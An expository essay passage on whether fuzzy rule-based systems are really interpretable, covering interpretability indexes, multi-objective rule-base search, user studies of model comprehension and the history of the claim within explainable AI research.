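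In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009), Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez compared the most common indexes with the answers to a web poll and reported that no universal index had gained wide acceptance. They argued that understanding a fuzzy system depends on the reader's experience, preferences and knowledge. Several years later, Alonso and colleagues still considered a universal index to be missing. They recommended using objective indexes to compare models of the same problem and subjective ones to design a model for a particular user.

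Researchers have continued to add indexes. *Assessing interpretability of data‐driven fuzzy models* (Júnior, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) applied four existing measures, including Nauck's and the co-firing index, to three kinds of fuzzy model, then proposed a new one that combines different aspects of interpretability. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, 2025) instead presented a tool that calculates several complementary criteria, some of which mattered less to users than the researchers had expected. When the criteria are reported separately, readers can see a bad score for meaning even if the score for length is good. A combined index needs weights, so somebody has to decide how many extra rules are acceptable in exchange for a clearer word.

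### Modelling the reader's effort

If the right weights depend on the reader, one solution is to include the reader in the formula. *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index* (2010) proposed an index that designers could adapt to a user's preferences. In July 2026, Sabbatini, in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, published a more detailed model that estimates the mental effort of understanding a set of rules:

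W = C^γ_C × B^γ_B

E = s^γ_s × (average W) × α^γ_α

W is the effort needed to understand one rule. C is the complexity of its conditions, and B is the number of alternative ways to satisfy them, so "petal length is high or petal width is high" has a B of 2. E is the effort for the whole set, and s is the number of rules. The factor α is 1 if a reader can read the rules in any order. If each rule applies only when the earlier ones do not, α is (s + 1)/2, because the reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind. Each of the four exponents is above 1 if the reader finds that kind of complexity especially hard, and below 1 if she tolerates it well.

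Sabbatini wrote six sets of rules that classify irises by the length and width of their petals. All six make the same or similar decisions, but they differ in form. He calculated the effort each set would require from five imaginary readers, using exponents of 0.7, 1 and 1.3.

| Reader | Set of rules with the lowest effort | Its effort | Effort for the fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | short ordered list with "and" and "or" | 16.0 | 36.0 |
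| Dislikes alternatives and large sets | ordered list with formulas that combine both measurements | 14.8 | 31.5 |
| Dislikes complicated conditions and ordered lists | unordered rules without "or" | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| Non-expert | ordered list from a decision tree | 13.1 | 46.1 |
| Expert | rules such as "at least one of these two conditions" | 15.3 | 28.2 |

A different set is easiest for each reader. The list from the decision tree requires the least effort from the non-expert, but the expert dislikes long ordered lists, and for that reader the effort is 43.9, the highest of the six. If real readers differ this much, no single ranking of models can be right for all of them.

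The fuzzy rules need the most effort from four of the five readers because Sabbatini's formula assumes that a reader has to relate a fuzzy term to the curves for all the terms. A condition that compares one measurement with a number scores 2 for effort, whereas a condition that uses one of three fuzzy terms scores 4. With seven terms, it would score 8. The result seems to contradict the original claim that everyday words make a model easier to understand. The assumption may be reasonable for someone who wants to know exactly what the model does, but someone who needs only a rough idea may well find "petal length is low" easier than "petal length is at most 2.9 cm".

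The model leaves out overlap and conflict between rules, and it does not compare a word's curve with what the reader means by the word. For the neutral reader, the effort is 3 × 4 = 12 for the original heater and 2 × 3 = 6 for the short heater, which has two terms. The short heater also has the lower effort for the other four readers.

No people took part in Sabbatini's experiment. He chose the costs, the exponents and the five profiles himself, and he leaves user studies to future work. His calculations confirm that the formula can distinguish between logically equivalent rule sets and that changing the exponents changes their ranking. They provide no evidence that a non-expert would find the decision-tree list easiest, or that a rule set with twice the score would take twice as much effort.

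## Optimising accuracy and interpretability together

A program can use an interpretability index to compare candidate models as it builds them, so a designer can ask for a model that is both accurate and interpretable. In 2003 Casillas and colleagues described two main ways to build such a model. The designer can start with a readable system, usually Mamdani rules with a shared vocabulary, and make it more accurate, for example by tuning its curves within limits. Or the designer can start with an accurate system, such as one with Takagi-Sugeno rules or separate curves for every rule, and make it more readable by merging similar curves and deleting rules.

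On the first route, the words start with their ordinary meanings but may lose them during tuning. On the second, a program selects curves for accuracy and the designer then has to find names for them. Merging may reduce 20 curves to three, but it doesn't ensure that "low", "medium" and "high" fit those three.

Either route leads to a single model, so the designer has to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for how much simplicity. In the mid-1990s Hisao Ishibuchi and colleagues had a program make this choice by giving every candidate one combined score:

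score = w₁ × (training examples classified correctly) − w₂ × (number of rules)

If the weights on correct examples and on the number of rules (w₂) are both 1, adding a rule must make the model get at least one more example right to avoid lowering the score. If w₂ is 10, it must get at least ten more right. Few designers could say beforehand how many more correct examples would justify an extra rule, and a different choice may produce a very different model.

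### Searching for many compromises at once

Multi-objective search does not need the weights. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose four rule bases have 2, 4, 5 and 9 rules, and error rates of 24%, 19%, 21% and 17%. The four-rule base dominates the five-rule base because it is both smaller and more accurate. None of the other three dominates another, so the search keeps all three. On a chart, the candidates that no other candidate dominates form a curve called the Pareto front, which runs from the simplest to the most accurate.

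Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007), in *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems*, used a genetic algorithm, which is a kind of evolutionary search:

1. **Encode the rules.** Each input in a rule gets one of 15 symbols. Fourteen stand for fuzzy sets, and the last means "don't care", which leaves the input out. With six inputs, the string "0102d0" is a rule with conditions on the second, fourth and fifth. The program joins such strings together to make a rule base.
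2. **Create a population.** The program makes 200 rule bases of 20 rules each, building every rule around a randomly chosen training example.
3. **Score each candidate.** It counts the training examples that the rule base classifies correctly, and the rules or conditions it contains.
4. **Make new candidates.** It combines rules from two good rule bases and changes some conditions at random. In about half of the new rule bases, it also replaces the worst fifth of the rules, partly with rules built around examples that the rule base got wrong.
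5. **Select.** It pools the 200 old and 200 new candidates and ranks those that no other dominates first. It sets these aside, finds the ones that nothing dominates among the rest, and so on, until it has ranked them all. The best 200 survive. To break ties, the program prefers candidates in sparse parts of the curve, which keeps the choices varied.
6. **Repeat.** After 5,000 rounds, the user receives every candidate that no other dominates.

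A single run of the search covered a million rule bases and, when the objectives were accuracy and the number of rules, typically returned 10 to 14 candidates. To choose among them, Ishibuchi and Nojima suggest first holding back part of the training data to find which size of rule base predicts new cases well. The user can then repeat the search on all the training data and pick a candidate of about that size.

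This search never moves a curve, so the meanings of the words stay fixed. But the 14 fuzzy sets for each input come from four separate partitions, with two, three, four and five terms. "Small" therefore has four definitions, and two rules can use it in different senses. Every rule also has a weight, which a reader needs to work out which rule decides a case. The search measures complexity only by counting rules or conditions, so it doesn't penalise either complication.

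### What the extra rules gained

Ishibuchi and Nojima tested their method on six standard data sets. For comparison, they also ran searches with a single combined score and varied the penalty for each rule. The table shows averages over 100 runs with different divisions of the data. The penalty for each rule was the same as for one misclassified example in the smaller systems, and a hundredth of that in the larger ones.

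| Data set | Smaller systems: rules | Training error | Test error | Larger systems: rules | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.4 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 22.8 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Diabetes | 6.6 | 18.8% | 25.0% | 33.0 | 17.8% | 25.2% |
| Glass types | 7.1 | 23.8% | 38.5% | 28.3 | 17.9% | 37.0% |
| Heart disease | 7.3 | 31.7% | 46.1% | 28.7 | 26.0% | 45.8% |
| Sonar signals | 5.4 | 6.5% | 23.6% | 29.7 | 3.6% | 24.0% |
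| Wine | 3.5 | 0.5% | 8.0% | 4.7 | 0.0% | 7.0% |

The larger systems had lower training error on all six data sets. On new cases they did slightly worse for breast cancer, diabetes and sonar signals, even though they had five to seven times as many rules. For glass and wine, the extra rules reduced test error by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The heart disease data are the most extreme case. When Ishibuchi and Nojima penalised rules so heavily that only one remained, the system could predict only one class, and its test error was 46.3%. Adding almost 28 more rules cut the training error by 20 percentage points but the test error by only half a point, so nearly all of the improvement was specific to the patients in the training data.

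A system can also be too small to classify accurately. When each rule had to contribute ten correct answers, the sonar systems shrank to about two rules and their test error rose to 29.6%. The error for glass was 42.9% with three rules. For these data, the first few rules reduced error substantially, while the next twenty reduced it little or not at all.

The trade-off looks so regular on training data because the rule bases with at most 30 rules include all those with at most seven, so the best of the larger group can't have a higher training error than the best of the smaller one. It can still have a higher error on new cases. In a separate run on the diabetes data, Ishibuchi and Nojima let the search continue for 50,000 rounds instead of 5,000. Training error fell further, but test error did not always improve.

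Ishibuchi and Nojima's multi-objective searches seem to do better still on new cases. For diabetes, the search with three objectives (accuracy, number of rules and number of conditions) has a test error of 21.8%, compared with 24.2% to 25.3% for searches with a combined score. But the 21.8% is the lowest test error among about 17 candidates from each run, while the combined-score searches produced only one candidate each. Picking the best of 17 after seeing the test results makes the error look lower, partly by luck, so Ishibuchi and Nojima call this a potential advantage.

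### Keeping tuned curves close to their originals

A program that also tunes the curves needs a second measure of interpretability, one that responds to changes in meaning. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, proposed one called GM3M, the geometric mean of three metrics. It compares each tuned triangle with the original:

- **Position:** δ = 1 − (distance the peak has moved) / (greatest distance allowed)
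- **Shape:** γ = (smaller ratio) / (larger ratio), where each triangle's ratio is the width of its left side divided by the width of its right side
- **Area:** ρ = (smaller area) / (larger area)

GM3M = ∛(δ × γ × ρ)

A score of 1 means that nothing has changed. A peak may move at most halfway towards its neighbour's original position, so the heater's "warm", which peaks at 20 °C, can move by up to 10 °C. Suppose tuning changes it from a triangle with corners at 0, 20 and 40 °C to one with corners at 2, 22 and 38 °C:

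| Measure | Original "warm" | Tuned "warm" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | peak at 20 °C | peak at 22 °C | 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 |
| Shape | 20/20 = 1 | 20/16 = 1.25 | 1/1.25 = 0.8 |
| Area | 20 | 18 | 18/20 = 0.9 |

GM3M is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.83. If the system has many curves, the program uses the worst score on each measure, so good scores for other words can't mask one badly distorted word. The limits on movement also prevent the fault in the heater tuned on the sunlit thermometer. "Warm" can't peak above 30 °C and "hot" can't peak below it, so their peaks can meet but can't swap order.

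Gacto and colleagues started with rules that a simple program had derived from data. Their search then deleted rules and tuned curves, with three objectives: low error, few rules and high GM3M. They ran it 30 times on each of nine real-world datasets and compared it with a search that also deleted rules and tuned curves but pursued only accuracy. Even the most accurate candidates from the three-objective search had fewer rules and better-preserved curves than the accuracy-only results, and they also had lower test error. In one example, where the search only tuned the curves, the candidate with the best-preserved curves had a GM3M close to 1 and about 37% less test error than the untuned system.

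Gacto and colleagues' program found more accurate models when it also had to pursue other goals. They explain that the extra objectives keep the population of candidates varied, so the search is less likely to settle too early on a mediocre solution. But they had also improved the search procedure, for example by restarting it when the candidates became too similar, so the experiment can't separate the effect of GM3M from the effect of a better search. Ishibuchi and Nojima compared multi-objective searches with searches that used a single combined score, using the same basic procedure for both. The single-score searches reached lower training error.

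GM3M also assumes that the original curves are sound. Gacto and colleagues recommend that an expert supply them, since the meaning of a word depends on the problem and the person, but in their own tests they divided each range evenly into three or five triangles. A high score in those tests means that "low" still covers roughly the lowest part of the range. That is useful to know, but no expert had said that "low" should begin or end there. If the starting point were the misleading short heater, whose "cold" applies fully up to 30 °C, leaving its curves unchanged would earn a perfect score.

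### When the index becomes the target

Optimising one interpretability index does not always improve another. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* reports two sets of experiments. One minimised classification error and the average number of rules that apply at once. The other minimised classification error and a logical view index, which concerns whether the rules obey the laws of logic. Reducing the number of rules that apply at once also reduced the logical view index, but the reverse did not hold.

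One plausible explanation is that a reader can reason with a rule that acts alone as an ordinary logical statement. But rules can obey logic even when several apply at once. The heater with separate rules for cold, dry air and cold, damp air gives the same output as its simplified version whenever the degrees of "dry" and "damp" add up to 1, although more of its rules apply. A program that minimised only the logical view index could therefore leave that overlap in place.

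Neither index measures whether the words keep their everyday meanings, which matters more during a search than when comparing finished models. If a search could move the curves freely, the short heater would beat the original on the average number of rules that apply at once. It would then stay on the Pareto front however inaccurate it was, unless the search found a candidate with an even lower average. A user who asked for the most interpretable candidate could therefore receive a model whose words are highly misleading.

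The program keeps whatever scores well, and there are usually more ways to improve a score than to improve what the score is supposed to measure. This resembles Goodhart's law in economics, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Designers can reduce the danger by blocking ways to raise the score without improving what it measures. Ishibuchi and Nojima fixed the curves, so their program could not shorten a rule base by redefining its words. Gacto and colleagues limited how far each curve could move and also scored the movement.

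Shukla and Tripathi (2012) warn in *A Review on the Interpretability-Accuracy Trade-Off* that evolutionary searches work less well as the number of objectives grows. Most candidates then beat each rival on at least one objective, so few dominate others and the program has little basis for choosing between them. Adding an objective for every possible fault therefore does not solve the problem. Gacto and colleagues left the number of inputs out of their objectives for this reason.

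### Whether accuracy has to cost interpretability

Shukla and Tripathi describe accuracy and interpretability as conflicting features, so a designer can improve either one by giving up some of the other. Casillas and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from Zadeh's principle of incompatibility. In the thesis *Explainability and Efficiency in Fuzzy Logic Systems*, Bhatia (2026) also calls the trade-off persistent, but reports that a mixture of Mamdani and Takagi-Sugeno rules had up to 19% less error than other fuzzy systems. Bhatia judges that the mixture lost no explainability.

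Zadeh's principle only weakly supports a general trade-off, because it concerns people's descriptions of very complex systems. It does not imply that a model with 30 rules will predict heart disease better than one with seven. Casillas and colleagues themselves observed that simplifying a rule base can make it more accurate on new cases by removing redundant and inconsistent rules.

Cynthia Rudin argued against the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in her well-known paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wrote that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age or a person's number of previous offences. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about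 as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use.

Rudin argued more generally that many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model before accepting a complex one, but it does not guarantee that one exists, and finding it can take a lot of computation. Images are a harder case. A single pixel means little by itself, and neural networks have a large advantage because they learn useful combinations of pixels. Rudin's answer was that designers can build some interpretability into the network, which is different from claiming that a short list of rules would do as well.

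All six of Ishibuchi and Nojima's data sets are tables of measurements, the kind of data for which Rudin's claim is strongest. They quote published results for six versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. The smaller fuzzy systems in the table matched or beat the best version of C4.5 on four data sets and fell within the range of the six versions on wine. On glass, their error was 38.5%, while C4.5's ranged from 27.3% to 32.2%. Even the larger fuzzy systems were less accurate than C4.5 on glass, so having too few rules was not the main problem.

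The shipbreaking data also consist of familiar measurements, yet a random forest predicted much better than either the fuzzy hierarchy or the small decision tree. A better simple model may exist, but the researchers did not find it. Pekaslan and colleagues found that with light noise in the training data, tuning the curves no longer gave an advantage on clean test data. How much accuracy a designer gives up by keeping a model simple therefore depends on the problem and has to be measured on new cases.

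### A readable model for desalination

Expert knowledge can reduce this trade-off by giving a program better variables to work with. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, a 2025 conference paper that appeared as a preprint in 2026, describes a model that predicts how fast water flows through a membrane when drawn by a difference in salt concentration. The researchers used formulas from membrane science to combine the original measurements into three inputs, including the difference in osmotic pressure that drives the flow. They also built a separate model for each combination of membrane type and orientation, since these do not change within a plant.

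With three terms per input, a full grid has 27 rules. The program deleted those that hardly ever applied to the training data, which left 15. It then fitted a formula for each rule's conclusion but never moved the curves for "low", "medium" and "high". At first the predictions were off by 32% on average. The researchers then tried 100 settings for a penalty that keeps the numbers in the formulas small, and the best setting reduced the error to 7.0%.

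They compared this model with a fuzzy system of 18 rules that a program had built around clusters of data. That system's average error was 8.2%. The two models' absolute errors were almost identical, at 0.486 and 0.49. The researchers describe no separate data for choosing the penalty, so this model's 7.0% error is probably somewhat optimistic. They also did not compare either model with a method outside fuzzy systems. The result is good evidence that fixed, expert-chosen curves can be at least as accurate as curves fitted to clusters, at least on these data.

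The comparison of rule counts is less informative. At the one decimal place the researchers print, the rival system's 18 rules include only four different ones, which appear once, three times, six times and eight times. Writing them as four weighted rules would make the rival the shorter of the two systems. Its real problem is its vocabulary, because three of its four curves for molecular weight peak close together and overlap so heavily that a reader would struggle to find different words for them. The researchers' score for this overlap, 2.610, can't be right, because their formula for distinguishability never exceeds 1, but the curves support their point.

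The readable model's conditions are in plain words, but its conclusions are formulas, which can mislead a reader. The researchers constructed the pressure input from a law under which water flows faster as the pressure difference increases. But in the rule for cases where all three inputs are "medium", the formula multiplies the pressure difference by −0.29. The model's overall prediction may still rise with pressure, because neighbouring rules also contribute. An engineer who read that rule alone would conclude that it falls, and the researchers did not ask any engineers to read the model.

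## What tests with people found, and why the claim persisted

Researchers who proposed conditions, indexes and search methods for interpretable fuzzy systems rarely asked anyone to read the results. The few who did either asked people how interpretable a system seemed to them or gave them a task, such as deciding whether the system had made a mistake.

### Asking for an opinion

*Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* reports a 2009 web poll that compared people's judgements with the most common interpretability indexes. The answers varied so widely that at first they seemed to have nothing in common, but after a closer comparison the researchers found several user profiles, groups of people who judged in similar ways.

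If people fall into groups like these, an average rating may describe none of them. For example, if half the respondents give a short rule base 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3, the average is 6, which nobody gave. This poll led to the index in *Combining user's preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, which designers can adapt to each user. The poll also gives some support to Sabbatini's later assumption that readers differ in what they find hard.

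People in the poll were much more confident about putting systems in order than about giving them numerical scores. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, therefore asked for rankings. At a fuzzy-systems conference in Naples in 2017, they showed 25 attendees printed cards for three systems that identify the species of an iris from four measurements. Each card showed one system's diagram, membership functions and rules.

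One system was flat, with a single large rule base. The other two each divided the work among three small rule bases. In the parallel design, two rule bases each took two measurements as input and passed their results to the third. In the serial design, the three formed a chain. The attendees ranked one set of systems that used two terms per measurement and another set that used three.

| Terms per measurement | Design | Rules | People who ranked it most interpretable | People who ranked it least interpretable |
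|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | flat | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | parallel | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | serial | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | flat | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | parallel | 27 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | serial | 27 | 4 | 10 |

The columns add up to slightly more than 25 for each set, apparently because some people ranked designs as tied. With two terms, the parallel and serial designs had 12 rules each, yet 76% of the attendees ranked the parallel one first and 8% the serial one. With three terms, the serial design had a third as many rules as the flat one, but one fewer person ranked it first, although more people ranked the flat one last. The number of rules clearly wasn't all that mattered to these attendees. Razak and colleagues' version of Nauck's index had also favoured the parallel arrangement of their seesaw controller, but only slightly.

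Razak and colleagues think the arrangement of the rule bases influenced the rankings, but they did not test why. One possible reason is that a reader can study the first two rule bases of the parallel design separately, whereas in a chain each step depends on the one before. The attendees disagreed more about which system would be simplest to design. Twelve ranked the flat system with 16 rules the simplest, and another twelve ranked it the most complex.

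A gap of 19 to 2 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample. But all 25 people were at a specialist conference, and other readers might rank the systems differently. The attendees also did not have to show that they understood any of the systems. Someone could rank the parallel design first because its diagram looked tidy, without being able to work out which species it would predict for a given flower.

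In 2025 Pontoizeau and colleagues tested published interpretability criteria with users. Some criteria captured properties that significantly improved interpretability in practical applications, but others had less influence than the researchers expected. A designer who optimises every published criterion may therefore give up accuracy to meet some that do little for readers.

Researchers can also ask people what the words mean. Razak and colleagues describe interviews in which Balazs and Kóczy asked people to define fuzzy sets and analysed how they understood "hot". A designer could compare such answers with a tuned curve for "hot" to see whether they still agree. None of the indexes based on counts or on the laws of logic allows this comparison.

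### Asking people to use the model

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* criticises the common practice of equating a model's simplicity with its comprehensibility. It lists several things people do with a readable classifier: classify a new case, explain a classification, check the model against what they know, and improve it.

Researchers can score performance on such tasks. Suppose somebody reads the three rules of the heater tuned on the sunlit thermometer and rates them 10 out of 10 for clarity. If asked what the heater will do at 20 °C, she would probably say that 20 °C is warm, so the heater will run at about 40%. The heater will actually be off, so her prediction reveals a misunderstanding that her rating did not.

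Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A reader may correctly predict the heater's output by following the rules and the curves, yet not notice that the output is wrong for a cold room. Noticing the error requires knowledge of heating that is not in the model.

### Specialists looking for a fuzzy classifier's errors

*A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations* (Fernández, Gámez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell when a fuzzy system was wrong. The participants were 26 researchers recruited through mailing lists for specialists in fuzzy systems. All had postgraduate degrees in computer science, and about three-quarters had doctorates.

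The system was a fuzzy decision tree that assigned each beer to one of eight styles by its colour, bitterness and strength. Experts had defined the terms, and each partition's memberships summed to 1, so the vocabulary met the formal conditions well. For each beer, participants saw the measurements, a picture of the tree that highlighted the active branches and showed their membership degrees, a description of what is usual for each style, and a sentence explaining the result. For half the participants, the explanation also included anything unusual for the chosen style, such as low strength in a stout.

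Each participant judged four of the tree's classifications, two right and two wrong, as correct, doubtful or incorrect. In each pair, one classification had high confidence, meaning that the winning style was far ahead of the second, and the other had lower confidence. The table combines the two groups.

| Tree's classification | Participants who called it correct | Doubtful | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
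| Right, high confidence | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, low confidence | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 16 | 6 | 4 |

Except in the easiest case, the specialists' answers were almost the same whether the tree was right or wrong. For each wrong classification, 16 of the 26 accepted it and only three or four rejected it. Even so, 17 agreed that the information they saw was useful for the task.

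Fernández and colleagues conclude that the longer explanations helped people detect errors. Participants who saw the longer explanations rejected a wrong classification five times out of 26, compared with two out of 26 for the others. The researchers report no significance test, and a difference of three answers could easily be chance. The group with longer explanations also took more time on every task, including 82 seconds rather than 29 on the last one.

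Assilian had used a similar record of which rules had applied to find the faulty rule in his steam-engine controller. But he had written the rules himself, and he already knew something was wrong because the pressure was wavering. The beer specialists had to decide whether there was an error at all, and an explanation of how a tree reached a wrong answer can sound as reasonable as an explanation of a right one.

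The result gives a reason to doubt that specialists can check a fuzzy model's output simply because they can read its terms and see which branches it used. It doesn't establish that the explanations were useless. Some beers of different styles have similar colour, bitterness and strength, so the information on the screen may not have been enough to reveal every error. No group saw only the measurements and the tree's answer, so the study doesn't show whether the tree and the explanations helped people or made wrong answers more convincing.

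### Tests of simple models outside the fuzzy field

Researchers working on other kinds of readable model had begun to measure users' performance earlier. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules as ways of presenting a model. Inexperienced users solved problems with them, and the researchers recorded the users' accuracy, response time and confidence. Decision tables did best on all three measures.

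A table, a tree and a list of rules can express exactly the same decisions, so a model's layout can affect how well people use it even if its logic doesn't change. Indexes that count rules, conditions or terms would not reflect a change of layout.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, carried out a much larger set of tests, with 3,800 participants from the general public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The simpler version of the model was a formula with two features:

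predicted price = a + $350,000 × number of bathrooms + b × floor area

Here a and b are fixed numbers. The other version added six features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula with its numbers, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose them so that, with one exception, both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

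In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A transparent model can evidently show people so much detail that its predictions become harder to guess.

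Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by following it closely. Participants who saw the two-feature formula did not follow it significantly more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction for it was much too high because the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Some participants were shown the formula, which included the cause of the error, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the model's prediction than those of participants who could not see the formula.

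Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | How well people who saw the formula corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | worse than people who did not see it |
| 2 | 750 | cut prices to a tenth, closer to typical US prices | worse than people who did not see it |
| 3 | 1,000 | asked for an estimate before introducing the model | better than in the first two experiments |
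| 4 | 800 | pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants | worse without this help, but about the same with it |

The second experiment makes it unlikely that unfamiliar New York prices caused the effect. The third and fourth suggest that people who were busy reading the formula overlooked how strange the apartment was. The disadvantage shrank or disappeared when they had thought about the apartment beforehand or a note drew attention to it.

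The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ meaningfully between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

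People's opinions of a model did not always match how they used it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Rankings like those from the Naples conference may be weak evidence of what people would do with a system.

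These participants spent a short time on an online task with a regression formula, not fuzzy rules. An engineer who works with one controller for years may learn where it goes wrong. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against assuming that people who can predict a model will also catch its mistakes. They also suggest an easy remedy, which is to ask people to judge a case themselves before they see the model.

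### From assumption to research subject

The tests came late in the history of fuzzy systems. Alonso and colleagues divide that history into three phases: researchers took interpretability for granted until 1990, concentrated on accuracy in the 1990s, and studied interpretability as its own subject after 2000. Some researchers had begun to argue in the 1990s that fuzzy models were not inherently interpretable, and two books published in 2003 did much to draw the field's attention back to the question.

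According to Alonso and colleagues, the number of publications on the subject grew exponentially until 2009, then fell to its 2003 level by 2012. They urged other researchers to keep working on interpretability but did not say what caused the decline.

Part of the drop may be an artefact of the count. Databases often add papers late, which would make the most recent years look emptier than they were. No year had more than 38 publications, so a few conference sessions could noticeably change the curve. Researchers may also have moved to other topics, though the boom in neural networks that followed their 2012 success at image recognition came too late to start a decline that had begun by 2010. Nobody has tested these explanations.

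Attention returned under the name *explainable AI* (XAI), research on making AI systems' decisions understandable to people. The American defence research agency DARPA had made explanation a goal, and the European Union's new data-protection law referred to a person's right to an explanation of an automated decision. Alonso-Moral and Mencar, in *Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, invited papers on any area of XAI for a special journal issue, with particular attention to fuzzy methods. They received 31 submissions and accepted five.

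### Two groups of researchers

*A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* (2018) examined how fuzzy research fitted into this larger field. In October 2017 the researchers searched a large database for papers with words such as "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "explainable" in their titles or keywords. They kept 3,737 papers from 2000 to 2017 in computer science, mathematics and engineering. Of these, 1,054 (28%) concerned fuzzy systems, an average of about 59 a year, so Alonso and colleagues' earlier chart must have used a narrower definition of the subject.

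The most cited paper in the collection was a review of methods for designing interpretable fuzzy systems. By this count, fuzzy researchers were a large part of the field before most people had heard of XAI. But their share depends on the search terms. Fuzzy researchers usually wrote "interpretability", while a paper on how expert systems explain their advice might use none of the search terms and so not be counted.

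The researchers then drew a map of which authors other papers cited together. They calculated the strength of each link as

strength = (number of papers citing both authors) / √(citations of first author × citations of second author)

If one author has 100 citations, another has 400, and 50 papers cite both, the strength of their link is 50 divided by the square root of 100 × 400, which is 50/200, or 0.25. Dividing by the square root keeps famous authors from appearing closely linked to everyone just because many papers cite them.

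On the map, fuzzy-systems researchers formed two compact clusters, clearly separate from the other researchers, who were more scattered. The United States led the field as a whole but was not among the five leading countries for fuzzy work, the most cited of which came from Europe. Fuzzy-systems researchers also tended to use "interpretability", "comprehensibility" and "understandability" as synonyms, while other researchers distinguished between them more. The study called the separation unnecessary and urged the two groups to work together.

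Razak and colleagues' paper fits this pattern. It cites earlier studies with people by other fuzzy researchers, including those who ran the 2009 web poll, but not Huysmans and colleagues' tests of tables, trees and rules. By 2024 there was more contact with research outside the field. Fernández and colleagues drew on general guidelines for evaluating explanations with people when designing their study, and they gave participants a task with right and wrong answers.

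### Why people kept calling fuzzy systems interpretable

Specialists noticed early that the claim persisted without evidence to support it. The introduction to *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011) criticized a "misleading but widely extended belief", even among some fuzzy researchers, that a fuzzy system is interpretable regardless of its design. It added that a fuzzy system can even become a black box. Six years later, Hüllermeier still thought it necessary to call the interpretability of learned fuzzy models a myth.

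The specialists' writing shows how the belief could persist despite such warnings. Alonso and colleagues write that using fuzzy logic is not enough to make a model interpretable. In the same chapter, they call interpretability a distinguishing feature of fuzzy rule-based models and recommend that designers "naturally" prefer these models whenever interpretability is important. The statements are consistent if the second refers to carefully designed systems, but someone justifying the choice of a fuzzy method can quote the second without the first. Fernández and colleagues call their fuzzy decision tree a "white box", although most of the specialists in their study accepted its errors.

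There was also little evidence from readers that could have contradicted the claim. Razak and colleagues describe their 2017 survey, which came more than 40 years after the steam-engine controller, as the first user study of how interpretability relates to the complexity of designing fuzzy systems. According to *Fingrams*, many authors had proposed measures of readability, but comprehensibility had received much less attention.

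These facts are on record, but how much each helped the claim persist is conjecture. Papers mostly cited fuzzy researchers alongside one another, which may have protected the claim from people who would have asked for tests with readers. Researchers who had built a model, or many like it, may also have judged its clarity by how easily they could follow it themselves. The claim was plausible for the small, expert-written controllers that made fuzzy systems famous. A newcomer who had read the heater's three rules could easily assume that a system with 300 learned rules was just as easy to understand, because both consist of sentences about "cold", "warm" and "hot".

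## Present-day models trained to be readable

In some newer models, as in fuzzy systems, training shapes the part that people read. That part may be a list of named concepts, a set of curves, a sparse wiring diagram or a page of written reasoning. In each case, the designers hope that training can make the model accurate without making the readable part misleading.

### Concepts between the input and the answer

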